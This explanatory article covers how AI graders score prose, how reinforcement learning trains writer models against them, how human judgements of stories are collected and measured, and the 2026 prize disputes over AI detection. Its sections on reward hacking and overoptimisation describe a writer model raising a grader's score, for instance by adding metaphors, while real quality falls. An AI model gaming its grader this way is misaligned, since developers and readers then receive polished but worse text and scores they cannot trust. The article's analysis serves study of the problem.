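# AI graders of writing quality: how weak graders produce fluent but poor text

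## How a model comes to write for its grader

Developers train language models on work that a computer program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Because no program can check whether a short story is good, developers have another language model score prose, and they train the model that wrote it to raise the score.

The two cases differ by degree. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places mathematics and code at one end of a spectrum, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and long conversations, which have no reference answer, at the other end. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on graders for fiction, adds that machine-written text is often wordy, which makes its quality even harder to verify.

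The writer model, which most papers call the policy, is the model being trained to write texts that get higher grades. A grader is any model that scores or ranks texts. Most graders of prose are either reward models or LLM judges, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists both alongside the rule-based checks used for mathematics and code.

A reward model learns from examples of which texts people preferred, then gives a text a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual construction, in which developers add a small layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the end of the text into a score. The score comes with no explanation, which *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) counts as a weakness of existing story graders because a score alone doesn't show why one story is better than another.

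An LLM judge is a general language model with instructions to score a text or choose between two. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its choice briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the answers' length and order, evidently because the prompt's writer expected these to sway judges. Judges and reward models can overlap. Jia and colleagues train a model on preference data, like a reward model, but it works like a judge. It writes principles for the two texts it is given, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each.

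A judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert gives an example with ten items, for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which is easy to check. Another asks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity, but doesn't explain how to recognise it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They defend reward models for open-ended tasks on this ground, because preference data can carry information that nobody has managed to put into a list.

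Developers use graders both to rank finished models and to train unfinished ones, and the same fault does different damage in each use. In a ranking, a grader that overvalues long answers will place a wordy model too high, but it won't make the model any wordier. In training, the writer model is updated after every batch toward higher scores, so the next batch contains more of whatever earned them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that an error which is rare in the starting model's output can become common once training selects for it. Best-of-n falls between these two uses. The writer model generates n texts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, but the grader's errors affect which text is kept, and a larger n gives the grader more chances to pick a text it overrates.

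### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two stories they prefer than to give a story a number, so a reward model has to get its numbers out of comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of a text is e raised to the power of its score, a little algebra turns this into:

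P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Say story A scores 2.0 and story B scores 1.0. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a reader will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The developer trains the reward model on pairs of texts in which a person has already chosen one. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen texts and lowers those of rejected texts.

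The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift their reward models' scores to a common zero before comparing them.

The formula also doesn't include readers' reasons for preferring a text. If readers in the data tended to choose stories with tight plots, and those stories also had many metaphors, then giving metaphors a higher score lowers the penalty just as rewarding tight plots does, and metaphors are probably easier to detect. Each text also gets a single score for all readers, so if half of them love ornate prose and half can't stand it, the best the model can do is a middle score that matches neither group's opinion. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation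 of human preferences, which seems about right.

### One training step

The developer needs a rule for turning the grader's scores into changes in the writer model. A common one is group relative policy optimisation, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Jia and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues both adapt it to writing. The writer model produces several texts for the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The method then subtracts the group's average score from each text's score to get that text's advantage. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

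Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the writer model produces four. Their scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.0.

| Story | Score | Advantage | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.0 | more likely |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | no push either way |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | less likely |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | less likely |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The training step changes the model's parameters so that each token of story A becomes more probable at its position in the story. The model will almost never write story A again word for word, but the same parameters produce its answers to every other prompt, so the habits that went into A become a little stronger in those answers too.

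*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures their spread. Baldo and colleagues leave this step out, and the choice matters for prose. If the grader can barely tell four stories apart and scores them 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, the division gives them the same advantages as the lighthouse stories (about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8). A difference of a few hundredths, which may be noise in the grader, then moves the writer model as much as a difference of a whole point. Without the division, these four stories would move the model fifty times less than the lighthouse stories.

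Suppose story A scored 2.0 only for its metaphors. Its keeper acts without any motive, and its ending contradicts its opening. Story D is plain and well plotted. Because the method gives every token in a story the same advantage, the training step strengthens A's muddled ending as much as its metaphors. It weakens everything in D, including the sentences that made the plot work. *DeepSeekMath* describes a finer version in which the grader scores each step of a solution separately, but it is hard to see how a story could be divided into steps that can be graded separately.

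The muddled ending is partly an accident of one batch. Over many batches, bad endings will turn up in both high-scoring and low-scoring stories, so the pushes for and against them should roughly cancel. The pushes towards metaphor accumulate, because we are supposing that the grader raises the score for metaphors every time. A training run is long enough for this habit to build up. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories, they sampled 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or about a hundred thousand stories.

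The method also has no stopping point, because it compares each story only with others from the same group. When all four are full of metaphor, the one with the most still gets the positive advantage.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without improving what the grader is supposed to measure. It can happen without any scheming by the model, despite what the term suggests. In the lighthouse example, the writer model only produced four stories, and the rest of the process was arithmetic on their scores.

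Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward (the score that stands in for what the designer wants) leads to poor performance on the true reward (what the designer actually wants). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under it, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all the ways a model could behave, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a grader that gives every text the same score is useless.

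That result concerns everything a model could do, so it leaves open whether training will lead to the harmful behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that reducing a complex aim to a single number does not mean hacking must follow, since a single number can rank texts correctly for a particular task. Hacking occurs when the score has a gap and the training is strong enough to exploit it, as happens in practice with trained graders. The gap may be an omission, such as a rubric with no item about plot, or a misjudgement, such as a grader that counts any surprise ending as good plotting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reduction objective compression, and attributes hacking to the combination of compression, strong optimisation, and the changes that grader and writer model force on each other over time.

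*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that a model has hacked its grader only if the results are worse than the starting model's. In its example, a traffic controller is scored on average speed. The cars it controls block the on-ramps of a motorway, so traffic on the motorway flows freely and the average rises, but the drivers on the ramps cannot move and the overall result is worse than ordinary human driving. By the same test, a writer model has hacked its grader when readers prefer the stories it wrote before training. The looser definition above also covers cases where the score rises while the quality of the stories stays the same.

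Overoptimisation is the form of this problem that develops over time. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimising a learned proxy so far that the true objective eventually suffers, and they link it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. At first, score and quality rise together. The lighthouse stories, for example, may well have started out flat, and a few metaphors may have improved them. Later, quality levels off and begins to fall while the score keeps rising.

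Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised writer model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what its designers wanted.

Ordinary noise in the grader would not cause the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the score is true quality plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real and half is luck, so quality still rises whenever the score does. For quality to fall, the errors have to behave differently. For instance, the grader might overrate text that uses a feature such as metaphor, which the writer model can keep adding and which does harm in excess.

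### Fluency and quality

Prose written for a grader can still be grammatical, which is a large part of why the problem is hard to see. Fluency means grammar, smoothness and idiom, while quality depends on whether the text makes sense, suits its purpose, says something in a fresh way, and keeps its effects under control. An invented line from story A reads, "Grief moved through the lamp room like a tide that had forgotten the name of its shore." The grammar is sound and the rhythm is pleasant. But the simile doesn't make sense, because tides do not know the names of shores, and the reader learns nothing about the keeper or whom he has lost. If the prompt asked for a comic story, the line doesn't suit it either.

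A writer model is fluent before anyone grades it, because in pretraining it learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of human text. Nearly every sentence of that text gave it practice in grammar and idiom, and when it got word order wrong, it predicted badly and training corrected it at once. Whether an image suits its story makes little difference to predicting any one token. Pretraining also doesn't favor good writing, since the model has to predict the clichés in a bad novel as well as the sentences in a good one. Learning to predict text may even make the model's writing less fresh, because the most predictable phrase is usually one that many people have already used.

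Lambert illustrates fluency without purpose by having Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained, continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Most of the sentences are well formed, but the passage has no particular subject.

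Because the writer model starts out fluent, fluency has little effect on the training step. If all four lighthouse stories read smoothly, the grader adds about the same amount to each score for smoothness, and subtracting the mean removes it. The advantages then depend on whatever else differs between the stories. A grader that is excellent at telling clean prose from broken prose might still be unreliable at judging those other differences.

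Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the writer model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. According to Lambert, overoptimisation that gets out of hand can end in repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. The penalty strongly discourages this kind of gibberish because it is largest where the trained model favours text that the starting model found very improbable. It does little to discourage an extra polished metaphor, which the starting model did not find improbable.

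## Collecting human judgements of writing

Before collecting the readers' choices that a reward model learns from, a developer has to decide which readers to use and what to ask them. A mistake in either decision is hard to fix later, because even a grader that fits its data perfectly will repeat the mistake.

### What to judge

Readers asked "Which of these two stories is better?" can interpret the question in several ways. Some may judge craft, meaning how well the writer handled plot, voice and sentences. Others may choose the story that better does what the prompt asked, the one they enjoyed more, or the one that was easier to follow. These criteria often favor different stories. A very funny sketch is a bad answer for someone who needed a eulogy, and many people admire novels they didn't enjoy. If researchers record only the choice, nobody can tell later which criterion each reader used.

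A developer can try to fix this by splitting quality into a checklist. Suppose the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet about a lighthouse keeper's grief, and the checklist requires iambic pentameter, a rhyme, a mention of the sea and an expression of grief. This invented couplet passes on every count:

*The sea was grey, and grey was all the sea;*
*The keeper wept, and weeping too was he.*

The couplet is also very bad. The second half of each line repeats the first, and the reader learns nothing specific to this keeper. The developer could add an item against repetition, but some other bad couplet would pass the longer list. Each item checks one property, while much of what makes a poem good is how its parts work together. Good poems also fail such lists, since poets break metre on purpose.

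A developer with a sensible list of criteria must still decide how much each one counts, which is a decision about what good writing is. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five public collections of stories that readers had rated. In one, readers gave marks for creativity, readability, relevance, understandability and attractiveness. In another, they answered fourteen yes-or-no questions adapted from a test of creative thinking. To get one number per story, Marco and colleagues added up the marks or counted the yeses. This equal weighting is a reasonable default, and it made a point for readability count as much as a point for creativity.

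Readers may not judge each criterion separately. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked for separate ratings of creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Correlations between the four ratings were 0.83 to 0.89 among expert raters and 0.64 to 0.74 among lay raters, and in the end the researchers analysed only creativity. Perhaps stories that are good in one way tend to be good in the others, but it seems at least as likely that readers form one overall impression that influences every rating.

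### Whom to ask

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique for measuring creativity. People who know the field each rate a set of works alone, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a checklist. The researcher then checks whether the ratings agree and, if they do, uses their average as the measure. The technique is based on the claim that people who know a field will largely agree without conferring or following a definition.

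Ismayilzada and colleagues call this technique the most common method of evaluating creativity. They also note a long dispute over how expert the judges have to be, though most of the evidence favours experts or near-experts over lay people. But agreement shows only that the judges share a standard, and they might share it because they all went to the same kind of writing workshop. A different set of qualified people could agree just as closely on a different ranking.

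Marco and colleagues doubt that there is one standard to find. Earlier studies had reached contradictory results, some finding that readers preferred machine-written stories and others finding that they clearly preferred human ones. Their explanation is that the studies asked different readers. The five collections contain 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Four of them compare as follows:

| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Readers preferred the machine text |
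|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | average writers | one small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 editors, scholars and teachers | the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Down the table, the preference for machine text falls as the readers become more expert, but the human writing it is compared with also gets better. Business students might also have preferred *New Yorker* fiction to GPT-3.5's writing, so we can't attribute the whole fall, from 58% to 2%, to the readers.

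Marco and colleagues also analysed readers individually. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and swings in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the model relied on. Sorting the readers into two groups by these features alone produced one group of mostly lay readers and another of mostly experts. The lay group's choices depended more on elaborate sentences, rich vocabulary and readability, while the expert group's depended more on variety of theme, sentence rhythm and changes of feeling.

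This is suggestive, but each reader in the analysis had read stories from only one collection. A feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories they read, so the two groups may partly reflect differences in what the readers read. Marco and colleagues caution that the data are observational and that "expert" is an approximate label.

In a 2024 study, Ismayilzada and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the same stories to both kinds of reader. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores tell us little about current models, but the disagreement between the readers is still informative. Sixty people and sixty language models each wrote stories of at most five sentences around three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. The researchers removed unusable stories, which left 431. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing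 experience rated all of them without being told who had written which. Ninety-six lay people recruited online rated 273 of the same stories, with five ratings for each.

The two experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the machine stories on a five-point scale for creativity, while the lay raters rated the machine stories 1.19 points higher.

The lay raters guessed correctly 81% of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, so mistaking model stories for human ones doesn't explain their ratings. The experts guessed correctly 94% of the time, so they may have marked stories down because they recognised them as machine-made. The best predictor of a high expert rating was how much a story's content differed from that of the other stories written from the same three words. Lay ratings rose with the number of different words in a story and fell as its content became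 more unusual.

Expertise may not be the only reason for that difference. The models repeated themselves heavily. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. The experts read all 431 stories and almost certainly noticed the repetition. A lay rater read only about 14 on average (273 stories times five ratings, divided by 96 people), and so may not have seen a phrase often enough to tire of it. Such familiarity may also explain some of the wider dislike of AI prose. The two experts were also not professional writers or editors, although the paper cites research in which near-experts rate about as reliably as full experts.

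There is a decent case for asking lay readers, since they are most of a writer model's users and there is nothing wrong with their liking rich vocabulary. But training on their judgements could fill stories with unusual words, as happened with metaphors in the lighthouse stories, because a writer model can easily add them to any story. It is harder to fake a story that differs from others on the same subject, and a batch of stories can't all earn credit for being different if they differ in the same way. Experts' judgements, which favour such differences, therefore seem safer as training data, even when the intended audience is the general public.

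### Differences of taste

Experts also disagree with one another, partly because of error and partly because of taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, a 2026 paper, tries to separate the two. It draws on 15,000 judgements by professionals in five creative fields, who compared outputs in pairs, rated them for usability, visual appeal and how well they followed the prompt, and explained their reasons. The ratings and the stages of work, which included mockups, were suited to visual design, so the findings can't be applied directly to fiction.

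The professionals mostly agreed on what they could verify, such as technical correctness and whether a layout led the eye to the right things first. They disagreed about aesthetic direction and how risky an idea should be. The paper argues that a single quality score loses this distinction. Developers need to know where a model has to be correct and where it should follow the user's wishes.

The same division probably exists in prose. Readers of the muddled lighthouse story should agree that its ending contradicts its opening, but they may never agree on how many metaphors are too many. An average rating doesn't show whether readers agreed. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5, but in the first case all three readers found the story mediocre, while in the second one disliked it and another admired it. Developers can tell these cases apart if they keep each reader's rating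 and a sentence explaining it.

The line between an error and a matter of taste won't always be clear, since a contradictory ending might be the work of an unreliable narrator. Some disagreements also seem to reflect inexperience rather than taste. If lay readers like a phrase only because they haven't yet seen it thirty times, their view is likely to change as they read more.

### Quick votes

The cheapest way to gather comparisons is to let the public vote. A visitor to a voting website types a request, sees two anonymous answers and clicks on the better one. This can work well enough for factual questions, but the time people spend matters a great deal when they are judging a story.

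Two stories of 1,500 words each take about twelve minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who votes after one minute has read at most 250 words, less than a tenth of the total. They can tell how long each story is, how confident it sounds and whether the opening has a striking image, but not whether the characters' actions make sense, whether the ending follows from earlier events or whether the same image comes back four times. A grader trained on such votes therefore gets almost no evidence about plot.

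Collecting more votes doesn't correct for hasty voting, because it only measures hasty preferences more precisely. Paying people to finish reading both texts would help, as would asking them a question about the ending before they vote. Hemingway-bench, which ranks models by their prose, uses professional writers instead of a crowd.

The argument about hasty reading has little direct evidence behind it. The closest evidence comes from the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, where lay raters gave higher ratings to stories with more varied vocabulary, which a reader notices at once. But the stories were only about five sentences long, so anyone could finish them. If surface features swayed raters even then, reading more slowly won't be enough to fix the problem.

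### Two disputed prizes

Literary prizes seem to judge writing more carefully than a quick vote does, with experienced judges, several rounds of reading and time to argue. Yet in 2026 critics accused two prizes of honouring stories written by a language model. The writers and organisers deny this.

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) reports that a team of readers and then a panel of five judges, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut these to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a retired civil servant from Trinidad. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that the judge for the region praised its language as "precise yet richly evocative". Readers online complained that lines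 such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" made no sense. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, rated the story 100% AI-generated and also flagged two of the other regional winners.

Nazir denies using AI. He told Hodžić, in *He won a major short story prize*, that the sink was his mother's, that her kitchen faced east, and that she kept the metal shiny with car polish. He said his prose is polished because of how he works. Nerve pain makes typing difficult, so he dictated the story into a phone that showed only a few lines at a time, and he went over those lines repeatedly. Sharon Aruparayil, whose story Pangram also flagged, said in The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) that she had used no AI at any stage and could document her process.

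The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spoke to all the regional winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. In June, its director-general announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir later won the overall prize. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners since 2012, ended the partnership.

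In October the same thing happened to the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classed the whole winning story, "The Blue Fighter", except for a quotation from another author's poem, as AI-generated. The winner, Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). He said that the story came from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse, and that AI is in some ways biased against African writers. The organisers interviewed him, the judges and the story's first publisher. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of work. On 11 November the Caine Prize announced on its *Press* page that the review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stands.

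How far to trust Pangram's verdict depends on how often it flags human writing by mistake. The company says it does so for one text in 24,000, a rate that The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that sides with the accusers, regards as close to perfect. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites a 2025 test by economists at the University of Chicago, who put the rate at 0.005 or lower. The two figures are compatible, but the second allows for many more mistakes. If people had written all 7,806 Commonwealth entries, Pangram would wrongly flag none of them in most years at the company's rate, but about 39 at a rate of 0.005.

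An error rate measured on one kind of English may also not hold for another. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The Algorithmic Bridge replies that Pangram classed all 25 earlier Caine winners as human, along with an earlier story by Kundizeza. This is evidence against a crude bias towards flagging African writers, but it can't establish a very low error rate, because a program that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of classing all 25 as human.

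The organisers' evidence is also limited, because drafts can support an author's account of how a story developed but can't rule out every use of a chatbot. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the Commonwealth Foundation also declined to share its findings with Pangram's chief executive, who had offered to withdraw the accusations if the findings convinced him. Outsiders can't determine from public information who wrote either story.

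The dispute bears on human judging whoever wrote the stories. Experienced readers are badly divided over the same sentences even if the authors wrote every word, and if a model wrote one of the stories, experienced readers preferred machine prose to human work without noticing. In The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*, a columnist who has judged prizes argues that the better question about Nazir's story is whether a human really judged it. New Statesman's *Don’t blame AI for bad writing* (2026) likewise finds the story poor regardless of its origin, and blames the literary establishment. These are opinions about one story, and the judges who chose it, who have at least as much experience, disagree.

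A prize also gives its judges' errors many chances to affect who wins, because picking one story from thousands is best-of-n with people as the graders. Entrants can learn what the panel likes. Nazir told Hodžić that he had studied past winners for patterns that judges seemed to reward, then combined those patterns with his own creativity. Writers have always done this and no rule forbids it, but it means that human judges, like reward models, grade texts shaped to please them.

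### Measuring agreement

A developer needs to know how much the readers agree, whoever they are. Common measures of agreement can give very different results for the same two people. Suppose Ann and Ben each rank five stories from best to worst and decide which ones they would publish.

| Story | Ann's rank | Ben's rank | Would Ann publish it? | Would Ben publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
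| B | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| D | 4 | 5 | yes | no |
| E | 5 | 4 | no | yes |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. Ann and Ben agree on whether to publish A, B and C, which is 3 of the 5 cases, so their percentage agreement is 60%.

Rank correlation compares the two orderings. Spearman's version takes the difference between the two ranks of each story, squares the differences and adds them up. Here the sum is 2, because D and E are each one place apart. With n stories, the formula is:

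correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

This gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 would mean the two orderings were identical and 0 would mean they were unrelated, so by this measure Ann and Ben agree almost completely.

Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. Ann and Ben each say yes to 80% of the stories. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by luck. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

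kappa = (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement chance would produce, so Ann and Ben agree less often than chance on which stories to publish. This happens even though they have nearly the same taste and differ only over which of the two weakest stories to reject. With five stories, any of these numbers could easily be a fluke, but the same effect appears in large samples whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same.

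Pairwise comparisons avoid some of this trouble. Five stories make ten pairs, and Ann and Ben would choose the same winner in nine, all except D against E. If the stories appear in random order, two people who guess will agree half the time, so 90% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected value of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8. When a paper reports that two judges agree on 70% of pairs, the corrected value is 0.4.

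High agreement still doesn't show that the judges are right, as in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as raters give matching scores. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay raters and from 0.62 to 0.90 for the two experts. Three language models also judged the stories, and on the four quality ratings they agreed most closely of all, at 0.86 to 0.94. Yet these LLM judges put the machine stories 1.85 points ahead, further from the experts' verdict than the lay raters were. Amabile's technique depends on judges who know the field and reach their views independently. Three language models trained on much the same text can agree closely for reasons unrelated to a story's quality.

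### How many comparisons are enough

A developer who wants to know whether readers prefer a new writer model to the old one can show each reader one story from each model and ask which is better. If readers have no preference, the new model should win about half the comparisons, but it might win 12 out of 20 by luck. The developer needs enough comparisons to tell a true preference of 60% from an even split.

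Two conventions fix what "enough" means. Under the 5% level, when readers have no preference, the test should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time. Under 80% power, when the true preference is 60%, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time. These conventions correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors on the normal curve, a standard error being the typical random deviation of a result. For a single comparison the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 if there is no preference, and √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49 if the preference is 60%. The number of comparisons needed is then:

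n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

With 194 comparisons, the new model must win at least 111 (about 57%) for the developer to call the preference real. Detecting a 70% preference takes only about 47 comparisons, while detecting a 55% preference takes about 783. Small improvements in prose are therefore expensive to confirm with human readers, which is a large part of the appeal of AI graders.

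The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If one person makes all 194, the result describes that person's taste. Twenty people making ten comparisons each is better, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so ten answers from one reader carry less information than ten answers from ten readers. A standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of comparisons per reader and r is the correlation between one reader's answers. With ten comparisons each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the developer needs about 370 comparisons from 37 readers. Reusing stories causes the same problem. Comparing one pair of stories 194 times shows which story readers prefer, but hardly anything about the models that wrote them.

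Even a well-measured 60% preference for the new model can mislead, because it averages over readers. Every reader may lean slightly towards the new model, or half may choose it 90% of the time and the other half only 30%, in which case the two halves have different tastes.

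## Building an AI grader of writing

If a developer can't pay people to make hundreds of comparisons every time a writer model changes, they can build a grader to make them instead. The grader needs a standard of good writing, which four recent projects took from readers' votes, a written rubric, professional editors' corrections, and high-quality finished texts.

### Readers' votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench*, a collection of story comparisons, from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. There, one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. The forum holds more than a million stories, and the votes cost a developer nothing.

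Upvotes don't compare stories directly, though, because a reader can upvote one story without opening the others, and a story's total depends on how many people saw it. To turn totals into preferences, Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%, because they couldn't trust those comparisons. They also dropped stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).

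Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers keep a pair only if the later story got more upvotes. For example, if a story posted at 9 a.m. gets 100 upvotes and one posted at noon gets 40, they discard the pair because the head start might explain the gap. They would keep the pair if the noon story had gotten the 100 upvotes and the morning story the 40.

The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a reward model could have done fairly well just by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers removed more pairs until shorter and longer stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

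To check the filters, they trained a small model on less selective data. With about 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, its accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that controlled for posting time but not length, accuracy reached 70%, but the model strongly preferred longer stories. Training on the 43,827 filtered pairs gave higher accuracy than either set. The test pairs had gone through the same filters, which gave the filtered training set some advantage, but a model that mostly measures length is clearly a bad grader.

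Fein and colleagues then trained two kinds of grader on the filtered pairs: a Bradley-Terry reward model and a generative grader, which is a language model that reads both stories and outputs "A" or "B". The best grader of each kind picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of the test pairs. Among general models without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%. Corrected for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect grader scores 1, 78% becomes 0.56 and 73% becomes 0.46. With 2,480 test pairs, a five-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

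The researchers also trained generative graders to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. Accuracy fell to 72%, although larger versions got back to 74%. Fein and colleagues think written reasoning, which helps with mathematics and code, adds noise to judgements of stories. The graders may also have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning, and GPT-4.1 was right only 70% of the time. Some reasoning was still useful, because the untrained judges were right noticeably more often when their explanations discussed the plot.

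All of these percentages measure how well a grader predicts Reddit votes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while losing stories tended to be dry or confusing. A grader trained on these votes will probably undervalue a quiet story with no twist. Some people also vote for social reasons unrelated to the story, and the researchers note that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

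The timing rule also means that the first story posted under a prompt can never win a pair, so the grader may learn to mark down any traits that quickly written stories share. Because the training stories date from before 2023, people must have written nearly all of them, so the grader has had little chance to learn the faults of machine prose, such as a stock phrase that turns up in thousands of stories.

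To see whether the grader could judge machine prose anyway, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They asked 46 crowd workers to compare the grader's highest-rated story for each prompt with its lowest-rated. The workers preferred the highest-rated story 57% of the time and the lowest-rated 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task, so the training had helped. But 57% is a small majority, given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Perhaps the models' stories for any one prompt were too alike for the choice to matter much.

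Building this kind of grader takes little compute once the data exist. Training took between three hours and a day on a machine with eight GPUs, and the whole project used about 500 GPU-hours.

### A rubric

A developer with no preference data can write down a grading standard and give it to a general model. Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a public ranking of language models, works this way. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, the judge could no longer distinguish the best models on the second version. The third version's prompts therefore ask for things that models do badly, including humour, romance, movement through physical space and unusual first-person narrators.

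Each model writes three answers to each of 32 prompts, 96 texts in all. The judge first scores every text against a rubric, which gives a rough idea of where the model belongs in the ranking. It then compares the model's texts with those of its neighbours in the ranking on nine criteria:

- character authenticity and insight
- interest and originality
- writing quality
- coherence of plot, character choices and metaphor
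- following the prompt
- world and atmosphere
- avoiding clichés
- avoiding flowery wordiness and showy vocabulary
- avoiding gratuitous metaphor and poetic overload

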